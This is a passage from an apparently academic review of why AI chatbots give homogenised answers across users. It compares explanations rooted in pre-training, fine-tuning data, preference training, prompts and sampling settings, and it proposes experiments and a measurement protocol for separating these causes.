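Under both views, a base model should give varied answers to an ordinary prompt, and variety should drop sharply at SFT. The 62% loss that Karouzos and colleagues measured at that stage in Olmo 3's Think line therefore fits either view. The similar variety of the final Think and Instruct models also fits either, since it could come from their shared base model or from the few teacher models that wrote most of the fine-tuning answers for both models.

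If the fine-tuning data causes the narrowing, training on varied answers should preserve most of the base model's variety. If SFT mainly exposes existing preferences, the model should settle on favourites anyway. The experiment with 30 unrelated metaphors supports the second prediction, but the favourites' average share was 39%, so fine-tuning data could still make them considerably more dominant.

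They also disagree about whether data can reverse a preference. Dierking and colleagues reversed some models' leanings with one-sided training, which fits the fine-tuning-data view better. So does the sandwich example, which took hold after several copies. But Fortier and colleagues mostly tested single examples, so the two results may simply reflect different amounts of training pressure.

Post-training can also change how repetitive a model's answers are. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models that descend from the same base. One gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, and the other did so in 7. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. Any preferences that pre-training left in the shared base therefore did not determine how much variety users of the two models would see.

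### Shared pre-training text

Pre-training could also explain why models from different developers produce similar outputs. Developers draw much of their text from the same public web, so their base models may learn the same associations. The three base models that Fortier and colleagues tested all tended to compare doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. All three also compared nostalgia to time machines, warm blankets and ghosts, though in different proportions.

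Samanta and colleagues found that a pattern from one family's base model could match the choices of another family's model after SFT. They take this as a sign that the task and data determine the pattern more than the particular model does. They did not measure how much training text the models shared, and they again searched for the best match after the fact.

Metaphors for time fit this explanation poorly. With the assistant-style opening, the Olmo 3 7B base model compared time to a thief in 85% of responses, while Llama 3.1 chose a river. Yet the sample replies that Fortier and colleagues print from the SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 7B all compare time to a river. There is only one sample from each version, and the prompts differed, but Olmo's agreement with Llama seems to have arisen after pre-training. Teacher models that favour the river metaphor could have caused it.

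Even if two companies shared no documents, their models might still learn to favour the same associations. Many writers compare time to a river, so removing shared pages from the training data would not remove that association. Researchers would have to vary the overlap between corpora to separate the effect of shared documents from that of a shared culture, and none of these studies did so.

### Do the favourites match human usage?

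A model that reproduced human habits exactly would favour some answers but be no more homogenised than people. Some of the answers that models favour do look human. In four studies that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people asked for a number between 0 and 9 chose 7. This is also usually the most common answer from tuned models asked for a number from 1 to 10. In Parikh's comparison with American students, at least one student had also given 92% of the models' top answers, but the models and the students had the same most common answer in only 5 of 14 categories.

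Word frequency does not predict the favourites well either. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues report, frequency in the pre-training corpus alone could not predict which answers models converged on. Parikh found only 14 of 96 categories in which the models' favourite was also the most common word in text among the answers they gave. Potato, for example, is a more common word than carrot but made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables.

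These counts may measure the wrong thing. A recipe that mentions potatoes ten times gives little evidence of which vegetable people name as an example. A better test would be to count how often each word appears in phrases such as "a vegetable like a carrot", or how often writers compare time to a river when they write a metaphor.

Some favourites probably did not come directly from human usage. A model may have put together the name "Elara Voss", for example, from familiar-sounding parts.

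People and models can favour the same answer but choose it at very different rates. If 28% of people choose 7, two people will both choose it about 8% of the time. West and Potts found that the official instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 chose 7 most of the time, so two users would both get it more than a quarter of the time. Human habits may explain why the model favours 7, but not why it chooses 7 so often.

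## The view that prompts and product settings narrow answers

On this view, a trained model can still give a wide range of answers, but users see few of them because short requests and shared product settings keep leading it to the same ones. People who write a metaphor for time draw on different memories, reading and moods. If a thousand users instead ask a model for one in new conversations, they may all give it identical input, so nothing about them can make its answers differ.

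### What surrounds a request

A chat product builds the model's input from several parts. The provider or an app's developer writes the system prompt. Some products add a user profile or notes from earlier conversations, usually called memory. The current conversation and the new request follow. A chat template, a fixed format the model learned in training, marks where each message begins and whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Sampling settings then control how software draws a reply from the model's probabilities.

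| Part | How it could narrow answers across users | How it could widen them |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Every request carries the same cue for an assistant's usual style | A plainer format might weaken the cue |
| System prompt | All users get the same instructions on tone and content | The provider could ask for unusual answers, or vary the instructions between users |
| Sampling settings | A low temperature or strict top-p favours the commonest answer | Looser settings let rarer answers through |
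| User profile | Users with the same profile may get the same stereotyped answer | Users with different profiles may get different answers |
| Memory | One user may keep getting the same themes | Each user has a different context |
| User's wording | Short, similar requests lead to the same answer | Details and instructions lead to different ones |

Any part of the prompt that all users share shifts their answers in the same direction. If a model asked for a metaphor gives a river 80% of the time and a thief and a weaver 10% each, two users get the same metaphor 66% of the time. A new system prompt that swaps the shares of the river and the thief leaves that rate unchanged. If the provider instead assigns each user one of three system prompts at random, each favouring a different metaphor by the same margin, each metaphor makes up a third of all answers and two users match only a third of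 the time.

### The chat template as a cue

*The Price of Format* (2025) directly tests the effect of the chat template. For each model, the researchers kept the fine-tuning data fixed and changed only the prompt format, using either the full chat template or a minimal, natural prompt. The full template reduced variety in every model and type of task they tried. Replies varied less in both meaning and structure, and in the Qwen3 family the reduced variety in meaning persisted in the larger models.

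A likely reason is that the same markers surround every SFT example, so the model learns to associate them with the kind of reply in those examples. Fortier and colleagues found that the phrase "Sure! Happy to help." had a similar effect on the base models they tested.

Each model's weights were the same under both formats, so fine-tuning had not removed all of the extra variety. But the template matters only because of what the model learned from examples that used it, so this result doesn't show that the format is responsible instead of the training data. A model may also write worse without the format it was trained to use, and extra variety that comes from bad answers doesn't help users. People who use an ordinary chat app also can't remove the template.

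### Rewording the request

Small changes in wording can leave the answer unchanged. Jiang and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor about time with verbs such as "create", "compose" and "generate". All the replies they print to these versions, from a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, compare time to a river. The researchers chose these replies to illustrate repetition, so they show that it can persist after rewording but not how often it does. Schaeffer and colleagues compared "a metaphor about time" with "a metaphor involving time" on thirteen models and found that most measures of variety agreed closely between the two wordings.

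Even a near-synonym can matter, however, as Parikh found when "a precious stone" drew diamonds far more often than "a gemstone".

Explicitly asking for something unusual has a more consistent effect. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote five rewordings of the prompt before seeing any results and tried them on their twelve topics and fifteen models, with fifty replies for each combination. The first asked only for a "creative" metaphor, the second for an original, memorable one without clichés, and the third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach.

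On average across the topics, all five prompts increased embedding diversity, both within each model and in the pooled replies. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising pooled Rao's Q from 0.341 to 0.443. Longer replies cannot explain this increase, because replies to the poet prompt were about a quarter shorter than replies to the plain request.

The rewordings did less to make the models differ from one another. Rao's Q, calculated on the models' average replies, rose by 4% with one rewording and fell by 3% to 12% with the other four. Two other measures, which count the directions in which the averages differ, rose modestly. A user who asks for a startling metaphor may therefore get a less common one, but switching to another company's assistant would not clearly add more variety than it does with the plain request.

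Embedding diversity can also rise because the wording varies more, so Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the core idea of each of 100 replies per topic for the plain request and two of the rewordings. They repeated this with a second sample.

| Average over twelve topics | Plain request | Poet | Avoid the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest idea's share of classified replies | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
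| Commonest idea's share of all replies | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

Among classified replies on a topic with these average shares, the chance that two users both get the most common idea falls from 23% to about 12%. The effective number of ideas also rises, but by little enough that the increase could be due to chance.

The proportion of replies that the labelling model could not classify also rose, from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45. An idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 replies shared it, so a prompt that produced forty new ideas, each in a single reply, would add forty unclassified replies and none to the count of ideas. The rewordings made the favourite less dominant, but the test cannot distinguish many new ideas from replies that were just hard to label. The researchers also did not establish whether the metaphors were as good.

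### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias, also proposed verbalized sampling, which means prompting a model for several answers with a probability for each. They expected this to draw out more of the variety the model learned in pre-training. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the method among earlier evidence that prompts can raise measured diversity.

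How a list of answers affects variety across users depends on how they use it. Suppose everyone receives the same five metaphors, with the river first. If they all take the first one, they all use the river, but if each person picks at random, two people will choose the same metaphor 20% of the time.

Software could instead draw one answer using the stated probabilities. If these matched the model's real probabilities, say 80% for the river and 10% for each of two other metaphors, the draws would reproduce the original mix, and two users would still get the same metaphor 66% of the time. Drawing answers this way therefore adds variety only if the stated probabilities are more even than the real ones or the list includes answers the model would rarely have given.

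### What sampling settings recover

If a single token decides the metaphor, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would change the 80%, 10% and 10% mix to about 59%, 21% and 21%. Two users would then get the same metaphor 43% of the time instead of 66%. The same change has less effect when one metaphor is more dominant. If the river starts at 99% and the other two at 0.5% each, the river only falls to 88%.

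Other settings can cancel this gain. Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Jiang and colleagues tried it at a temperature of 2, with the fraction set to 0.1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, so if the software applies the temperature first, min-p keeps a token only if its original probability was at least 1% of the top token's. In the 99% example, min-p would then remove both alternatives, and every user would get the river.

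Jiang and colleagues found fewer extremely similar replies with min-p sampling, but most pairs of replies still had a similarity above 0.8. In an earlier version of their paper, quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, they concluded that developers needed more general solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure does not show that prompts or other samplers would fail, and that Jiang and colleagues never showed that a change in training would work better. The version available in October 2026 is more moderate and describes decoding and training as parts of a broader solution.

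It is also doubtful that min-p increases variety at all. Schaeffer and colleagues separately reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. They found that the developers' original evaluation had left out a third of the scores, and that min-p had no advantage over ordinary samplers in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them.

Temperature changes the text, but not always in a useful way. Tevet and Berant's results suggest that it affects wording more than content, and results from Jain and colleagues suggest that raising it makes factual answers less reliable. A provider could use a higher temperature for stories than for arithmetic, but it would need software to tell the two kinds of request apart.

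### Telling the model about the user

If answers repeat because the model knows nothing about who is asking, giving it a user profile should help, but only up to a limit. Two users with the same profile and request get answers drawn from the same distribution, so the between-user number cannot exceed the effective number of profiles. For example, if the profile gives only the user's age group, and there are four equally common groups, the between-user number is at most 4.

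Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested profiles with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They selected 1,000 respondents and had seven models answer 55 of the survey's questions. The models answered with no information about the respondent, with a profile giving details such as age, education and occupation, or after a conversation that revealed such details over several turns. The researchers compared the models' answers with each respondent's own.

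Profiles improved the average correlation with respondents' answers in five of the seven models, by between 0.03 and 0.27. To see where the improvement came from, the researchers computed each demographic group's median answers and the share of respondents for whom the model's answers were closer to that median than the respondent's own. Replacing the model with another person from the same group gives about 50%. With profiles, GPT-5.1 reached 81% and Qwen2.5-72B 83%, but Llama-3.1-8B reached only 28%. Most models therefore gave answers that were too typical of the respondent's group.

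Adding profiles could not have made different users' answers more alike. Without a profile, every respondent's prompt was identical, so the between-user number was 1, and a profile could only raise it or leave it unchanged. Pooled diversity could still fall if profiles made each user's own answers much more predictable. Profiles fail to restore the variety within a group. Two teachers of the same age and region may disagree about religion, but a model cannot infer this from their profiles alone. Guessing the group's typical answer is reasonable with so little information, so the high percentages partly reflect what the profiles left out.

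Conversations gave the models more information, or at least made the stereotype less prominent. The figure fell from 81% to 32% for GPT-5.1 and from 80% to 40% for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 83% to 72% for Qwen2.5-72B. Most models' answers also matched the respondents' answers slightly less well than they did with a profile. GPT-5 played the users in these conversations, which could have affected GPT-5.1's result in particular. In a check on 80 real conversations, the pull towards the group also weakened in three of the four models tested.

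Memory might also make answers more varied between users, since stored notes can include interests and opinions that a demographic profile lacks. It would add less variety to the answers any one user sees.

The survey questions had fixed options and concerned values, so they provide little evidence about stories or metaphors. But Murthy and colleagues also varied whom the model was meant to represent, and no model matched the diversity of real people. If missing context fully explained the gap, supplying different contexts should have closed more of it, although a short description contains far less than a person's history.

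### Whether the model can still change its answer

A prompt can bring out an alternative only if the model can still give it. Dierking and colleagues call a model's ability to adopt a requested perspective "in-context steerability". For example, an assistant may suggest recipes with meat by default, but should stop once it learns that the user is vegan. A narrow default does little harm to users who say what they want, as long as the model remains steerable.

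In their experiments, the models could at first adopt either side of a cultural value on request, but training on one side gradually weakened this ability. In both RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty reduced it further after the same number of training steps. When steering failed on multiple-choice questions, the models chose the side they had been trained on, regardless of which side the prompt asked for.

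Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in free text, though more training weakened this ability too. A test with fixed options may therefore understate how accessible a perspective is to someone who asks for an essay.

Dierking and colleagues do not claim that their one-sided training is typical of deployed models, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that current models still respond when asked for unusual metaphors. But if training can also remove the ability to respond, prompts alone cannot explain every case of narrowing.

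### Who would have to write the prompt

Most people probably don't add instructions about originality when they ask for a metaphor. Suppose 5% of users add them and never get a river metaphor, while the other 95% get one 80% of the time. Two users chosen at random then both get a river 58% of the time, compared with 64% if nobody adds instructions. Even a prompt that always works hardly changes what the population receives if few people use it. Jiang and colleagues make a related argument that sampling methods place much of the burden on users.

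Schaeffer and colleagues reply that providers can set system prompts or rewrite requests inside the product, without effort from users. This makes prompting a realistic remedy, but their experiment reworded the requests and did not test whether a system prompt would work as well. They mention an earlier benchmark in which a system prompt asking for novelty was only marginally effective, as judged by a classifier trained to recognise distinct answers.

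Using the same instruction for every user also has drawbacks. A general instruction to be diverse can make factual answers worse, as a higher temperature can, so a provider would have to apply it selectively. Telling every model to avoid the most obvious answer might just make the second most obvious one common, as with mustard in Parikh's census. Varying the instructions between users would reduce this risk.

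Dierking and colleagues propose changing the default in training instead. For questions on which several perspectives should appear, the developer chooses a target share for each. Training then maximises the usual reward minus the KL penalty, on condition that the shares stay close to the target. If they match it exactly, the best probability of an answer y that takes stance s is

P(y) = t(s) × P*(y) / P*(s)

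where t(s) is the target share and P*(s) is the stance's total share under P*, the best distribution without the condition. Suppose P* recommends buying a house 98% of the time and renting 2%, and the target is an even split. Every answer that recommends renting becomes 25 times as probable, and every answer that recommends buying becomes about half as probable. The proportions among the renting answers stay the same.

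In the researchers' experiments, a practical version of this method improved the reward on one value while moving the model's default stances on another closer to their target. Users would not need to ask for variety, but the developer would have to decide which stances should be included and how large a share each should get.

### How much real requests vary

Repeating one bare request represents a population of users only if those users would have typed much the same thing. Conversation datasets offer some evidence of what users type. About 70% of the WildChat messages that Jiang and colleagues classified were open-ended. Of these, 58% asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming or ideas, with some requests in more than one category.

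The sample is much less useful for showing how differently people word the same need. Jiang and colleagues kept only English messages of 15 to 200 characters from conversations with a single request, and revised ambiguous ones for clarity. These steps remove long instructions, personal background and earlier messages, which would account for much of the difference between users' contexts. The researchers also grouped the requests by type, such as creative writing or concept explanation, rather than by what the user needed.

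Many of the requests are specific. One asks for a description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, and another for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Few other users would ask for exactly these things, so the replies to these requests will differ in subject from other replies even if the model uses the same template each time. Repetition in such cases is more likely to appear in phrasing and structure than in the whole answer.

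Other needs are common. One request in the dataset is "Create the first verse of a wedding vow." Several of the replies that Jiang and colleagues give as examples of similarity open with "As I stand before you today". A user who explains how she met her partner would probably get a more personal vow, though perhaps with the same opening. Repeated sampling of the bare request will exaggerate how alike users' vows are if most people add such details, but will produce vows close to what they receive if most type a single line. WildChat's full conversations could help to show which is more common, but someone would first have to find the different requests that express the same need.

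## Experiments that would separate the causes

Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 25% of its replies, and an assistant built from it does so in 80%. The fine-tuning data, the objective, the ratings and the prompt format all changed between the two, and one or more of these changes made the answers more alike. All five views predict that the assistant will repeat itself more than the base model, so this comparison can't distinguish between them. An experiment that does has to change one of these factors and hold the others constant.

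### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can test the effect of the objective by retraining a model on the same data with several values of β. Dierking and colleagues did this in their work on cultural values. For RLHF, they also varied the consistency of the preference data by reversing the label on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions.

Combining the two changes would give precise predictions. If the reward model treats all the questions about one value alike, reversing a quarter of the labels turns a unanimous preference into a 75 to 25 split, and reversing 45% turns it into 55 to 45. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, then at the objective's optimum with β = 0.1, the favoured answer's share is over 99.99% in the first case and 88% in the second. A model that ends up much narrower than this has not reached the optimum, so some of its narrowing must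 come from the training process. Researchers could apply the same check to puzzling results such as that of Kirk and colleagues, whose summaries became more alike when they raised β.

Dierking and colleagues used questions with only two possible answers, so they could compute the average reward and the KL divergence exactly instead of estimating them from samples. An exact calculation is impossible for stories but nearly possible for one-word requests, because a researcher can list most of the likely answers.

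To test the effect of the fine-tuning data, an experiment should change only who writes the answers and keep the base model, training method, prompts and number of examples the same. One run could use answers from a single teacher model, another from several teachers built by different developers, and a third from many people. Karouzos and colleagues leave such tests to future work. Olmo 3's Instruct line started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so two more runs would help. One would train the base model directly on Instruct's data. The other would train Think's checkpoint on a second round of Think-style data, to show how much variety comes back from retraining alone. Fortier and colleagues inserted only a few examples at a time, so they did not test large changes to the fine-tuning mix.

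To test whether combining all raters' preferences makes an assistant's answers more alike, a developer can sort raters into groups, fit a reward model to each group's ratings and train a separate copy of the assistant on each reward model. If the groups have different tastes, the copies' pooled answers should be more varied than those of one assistant trained on everyone's ratings. But each group supplies fewer ratings, and the extra noise could also make the copies differ. The developer needs a second set of copies trained on random groups of the same sizes. If their pooled answers are just as varied, the groups' tastes don't explain the added variety.

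Separate ratings would not help if every group preferred familiar text. Another training run could test for that by giving the same reward to every answer that passes a quality check. If the model's outputs narrow as much as they did with the original ratings, raters' tastes aren't needed to explain the narrowing.

Changing the pre-training text is the most expensive test, but repeating only the end of pre-training would be cheaper. Olmo 3's base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens and then on another 100 billion in a follow-up stage, about a sixtieth as many. A researcher could replace "river" with "weaver" wherever the follow-up text compares time to something, leave other uses of "river" unchanged, and then apply identical SFT to the edited and unedited models. If the weaver became the edited model's most common metaphor for time, the model's choice of metaphor must depend on the text.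 If the river remained the most common, the result would be less informative, because the first 6 trillion tokens would still contain the original metaphors.

The remaining two tests require no retraining. In prompt replay, a researcher sends the same real user requests to every checkpoint to find the stage at which users' answers become alike. Karouzos and colleagues did something similar with benchmark prompts, but benchmark prompts don't show how several people ask for the same thing. In a crossed design, the researcher sends each checkpoint both the users' own requests and one standard request to measure how much of the repetition depends on everyone sending the same words.

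The table gives what each view predicts if it is the whole explanation. "Fall" means a fall in the variety of answers across users.

| Test | Objective | Ratings | Fine-tuning data | Pre-training | Prompts and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower β, same data | Large fall | Fall, towards answers raters like | Little change | Same favourites | Little change if prompts vary |
| SFT answers from many writers | Gain at SFT, lost again in preference training | Gain at SFT, lost to raters' favourites | Lasting gain | Same favourites | Little change |
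| Separate ratings for each group | Each group's model still narrow | Different favourites in each group | Little change | Same favourites in each group | Little change |
| Edited pre-training text | As narrow as before | Raters' favourites stay | SFT favourites stay | Favourites change with the text | As narrow as before with one prompt |
| Real prompts replayed at each stage | Fall in preference training or RLVR | Fall in preference training | Fall at SFT | Favourites already present in the base model | Little fall at any stage |
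| Varied prompts and one standard prompt | Fall with both | Fall with both | Fall with both | Base model already narrow with some single prompts | Fall mainly with the standard prompt |
| *Result that would count against the view* | Same variety at every β | Same fall when all good answers score equally | Same fall at SFT when many people write the answers | Same favourites after a thorough edit of the text | Same answers to detailed, differing requests |

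The objective and the ratings have similar entries because the objective's optimum only amplifies score differences that come from the ratings. The run with equal rewards is the best way to separate their effects. Each view could be partly right, in which case the size of each effect matters more than whether it exists.

### Crossing prompts with training

The crossed design produces four numbers for each pair of checkpoints. The ones below are invented.

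| Effective number of answers (invented) | Varied prompts | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 20 |
| Deployed model | 10 | 2 |

Variety falls 20-fold from the top left to the bottom right, from 40 to 2. How much of this is due to training depends on which change comes first. If the model changes first, training cuts variety 4-fold, from 40 to 10, and using one prompt then cuts it 5-fold. If the prompts change first, using one prompt cuts variety 2-fold, from 40 to 20, and training then cuts it 10-fold.

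Neither order is more correct, so a common solution is to average the results from both. Because the reductions multiply, the average uses logarithms. It assigns training (ln 4 + ln 10)/2 = 1.84 of the total ln 20 = 3.00, or about 62% of the fall. Prompt uniformity gets (ln 2 + ln 5)/2 = 1.15, or about 38%. With two causes, this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors.

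If the two causes acted independently, training would cut variety by the same factor with either kind of prompt. In the example, that factor is 2.5 times as large with one prompt, so the causes interact. On the log scale, training with varied prompts accounts for 46% of the fall, and using one prompt with the base model accounts for 23%. The remaining 31% appears only when both changes happen together. Averaging the two orders splits that 31% equally between the causes, but this is a convention and doesn't show which cause produced it.

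Such an interaction could arise if training leaves each prompt with only a couple of common answers, but those answers differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose each user's own prompt returns as many answers as the standard prompt does. The base model then has a within-user number of 20 and a between-user number of 2, while the deployed model's numbers are 2 and 5. Differences between users would add little to the base model's variety but account for most of the deployed model's.

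The 62% figure could be the same without any interaction. Suppose another base model has an effective number of 40 with varied prompts and 12.6 with a single prompt, and its deployed version has 6.3 and 2. The total fall is again 20-fold, split 62% to 38%, but the causes do not interact. If users stopped sending the same prompt, the effective number would rise from 2 to 10 for the first deployed model, but only from 2 to 6.3 for the second. A provider deciding whether to vary its prompts needs to know which case applies.

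The share attributed to training also depends on the measure. If all the answers in each cell are equally common, the chance that two users get the same answer rises from 1/40 to 1/2. Averaging the increases in that chance attributes 55% to training instead of 62%. Researchers should therefore publish all four numbers, even if they also report a percentage.

Adding causes makes the design much larger. Five causes, each present or absent, have 32 combinations and 120 possible orders. Most combinations would need a separate training run, so a realistic study would cross two or three causes at a time.

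### Obstacles to a fair comparison

A base model needs a wrapper, text placed around a request so that an answer is the natural continuation. Wrappers change the variety being measured, as Fortier and colleagues found with familiar metaphors and an assistant's greeting. In the invented example, a wrapper that reduced the base model's one-prompt figure from 20 to 8 would shrink training's apparent effect on that figure from 10-fold to 4-fold, and the interaction would disappear.

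Researchers can limit this problem by trying several wrappers and using the same ones on the later checkpoints, which can also continue plain text. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn et al., 2025), a study of story writing, examined the effects of fine-tuning steps and conversation templates separately in small models. For comparison, it used 50 human stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. These human stories came from a collection published in 2018, so no chatbot wrote them.

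Quality must also be equal, or the base model's mistakes will count as diversity. Experimenters can count only answers that meet a fixed standard, or compare models that are equally good. Karouzos and colleagues compared two such models on algebra, one trained with reinforcement learning alone and the Think model with its chain of thought suppressed. Both got about 49% of answers right, but the first model's correct answers were twice as varied, a gap that different error rates cannot explain. For stories, someone has to judge what is good enough. A model used as the judge may reject a story for being unusual, so people should read a sample of the rejected stories.

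The prompts should come from real use, but people write prompts to suit the model they are using. Someone who has learned that one line is enough for ChatGPT might have written more for a weaker model. Conversations with several messages are even harder to replay, because the earlier replies came from the deployed model and a base model given them will tend to continue in the same style. Using only first messages avoids this problem but leaves out much of the context that makes users different.

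Finally, each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. Karouzos and colleagues think this starting model explains more of the difference between Think and Instruct at the DPO stage than the DPO data does. Four runs could test their explanation by training each line's SFT checkpoint on each line's DPO data. Each run would need repeating with different random seeds, because GX-Chen and colleagues found that models trained with the same objective sometimes settled on different answers.

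### An early experiment with writers

Padmakumar and He (2023) avoided several of these obstacles in their experiment for *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 experienced writers to write short argumentative essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with a base model (GPT-3) and one with a model tuned on human feedback (InstructGPT), in random order and each on a different topic. This produced 300 essays, ten per topic in each condition.

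When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to ask at least five times per essay but could reject every suggestion. Both models continued the writer's own draft, so the base model needed no special wrapper and every writer supplied a different context. Writers seemed to find the models equally useful. They accepted a suggestion in about 70% of their requests to each model, and the models wrote roughly a third of the text.

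The researchers had another model reduce each essay to its key points, then measured how much the wording of these points overlapped with that of other essays' key points on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 for those written with the base model and 0.166 for those written with the tuned one. Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than those in either of the other groups. At one setting for merging similar points, 79% of key points were unique among essays written alone, 78% with the base model and 74% with the tuned model.

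The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the writers' contributions from the models'. Key points typed mostly by the writers were about equally similar with either model, but those supplied by the tuned model were more alike than those supplied by the base model. The five suggestions the tuned model offered at a time also overlapped more with one another, at 0.20 compared with 0.11 for the base model. The essays therefore converged because the inserted text was similar, and the writers don't seem to have started thinking alike, at least within one short session.

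The effect was small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The tests treated the essays as independent, but the same people wrote in all three conditions and each essay's score depended on the other essays. Essays written with the base model were also slightly more alike than those written without a model, so the study doesn't show that base models have no effect.

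The design also cannot show which part of training was responsible. The tuned model had been through both SFT and preference training, and OpenAI classed it with the later GPT-3.5 models, so its pre-training may have differed too. Comparing a series of checkpoints from one open model, instead of the two OpenAI models, would be more informative.

Later studies support the overall finding but don't repeat the comparison with a base model. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three of them, including one by Moon and colleagues in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much to a group's variety of meaning as GPT-4's did. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers with no AI, one general assistant or two assistants with different roles, which could test whether assigning roles makes people's ideas more varied. No study seems to have directly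 replicated all three of Padmakumar and He's conditions yet.

The timing of AI help also matters. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, found that variety across writers was lost mainly when they were looking for ideas. A group whose members thought of their own metaphors kept the benefit of its differences even when AI helped later. Experiments with real requests should therefore separate people who want an idea from people who want help wording one they already have. Prompting strategies also need testing, because *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found no earlier study of how they change homogenisation in AI-assisted writing.

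### What a provider can do

A provider has the conversations, every checkpoint and the means to retrain. It can replay requests with their original system prompts and memory, then again with one of the two removed. It can also branch training at any stage, for example by running preference training twice from the same SFT checkpoint with different values of β.

The provider can also randomly assign users to different versions of the system. For example, half could get the usual system prompt and half could get one of several varied prompts. Apart from chance, any difference between the halves in how often two users get matching replies must then come from the system prompts. Users can react to the replies and ask follow-up questions, so this captures whole conversations that replay would distort. The provider could compare later checkpoints in the same way. A raw base model would be unsuitable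 for most users, so testing one would require replay or volunteers.

### What outsiders can do

Researchers with only API access can vary the wording, the system prompt and sometimes the sampling settings. Schaeffer and colleagues' test of reworded requests, which covered 54,000 replies, separates the effect of wording from differences between models. It can't separate the effects of different training stages, because an API normally gives access only to the finished model.

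API studies can still rule out mistaken explanations. Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who measured which sentences models pick as important, ran several such checks. GPT-5.4's agreement with itself beyond chance was 0.272 when they repeated the request and 0.248 when they paraphrased it, so the exact wording mattered little. Sending requests to GPT-4o through an intermediary made no detectable difference. Random selections had almost no agreement beyond chance with any other method's choices, as expected if the correction for chance works. The researchers also fixed their predictions before testing four models released after the original analysis.

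Open checkpoints let outsiders test the training stages directly. A university group could replay real prompts through Olmo 3's published checkpoints, try several wrappers and run small SFT experiments like those of Fortier and colleagues. Commercial models use different data and are often much larger, so the results might not apply to them.

Updates to commercial models can serve as natural experiments if someone has collected answers beforehand. Suppose the match chance on a fixed set of requests rises from 0.40 to 0.55 after a provider updates its model. Over the same period, a competitor's unchanged model goes from 0.42 to 0.44, perhaps because of small changes in the test software. Subtracting that drift leaves an increase of 0.13. This estimates the effect of the whole update, which may have included new data, new ratings and a new system prompt.

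An update that changes fewer things is more useful for separating causes. If a company's app becomes more repetitive while the same model version behaves as before through the API, the likely cause is the app's system prompt or settings. Outsiders would need to run their requests regularly, because providers withdraw old versions and rarely announce such changes in advance.

### A minimum protocol

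A provider could publish a useful study without releasing conversations or model weights. It would need at least the following steps.

1. Draw 200 groups of open requests from real traffic, each expressing one need, and sample 50 users from each group. Fix the groups, the unit that counts as the same answer and the predictions before looking at any replies.
2. Test four checkpoints: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after preference training and the final model. Run each with the same three prompt formats. Then run the final model again with the product's real system prompt, memory and settings.
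3. In every run, collect four replies to each user's own request and 200 replies to one standard request per group.
4. Apply the same quality standard to all replies, and report how many pass at each checkpoint. Have people check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected ones.
5. Retrain at least one stage with a single change, such as a different β or SFT answers from more writers, using more than one random seed.
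6. Publish the chance that two users match and the chance that one user's replies match, for every checkpoint and format. Give all four cells of each crossed comparison, with intervals that reflect the differences between request groups.
7. Collect answers to some of the standard requests from people working under supervision without AI, so that readers can compare the models' match chance with a human one.

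Excluding the retrained models, these experiments require 13 runs of 80,000 replies each, or about 1.04 million replies. Wright and colleagues collected 1.7 million for their study of factual claims, so a university group could do the sampling, and a provider should be able to do it easily. The retraining would probably cost far more, but a provider could use a smaller model from the same family.
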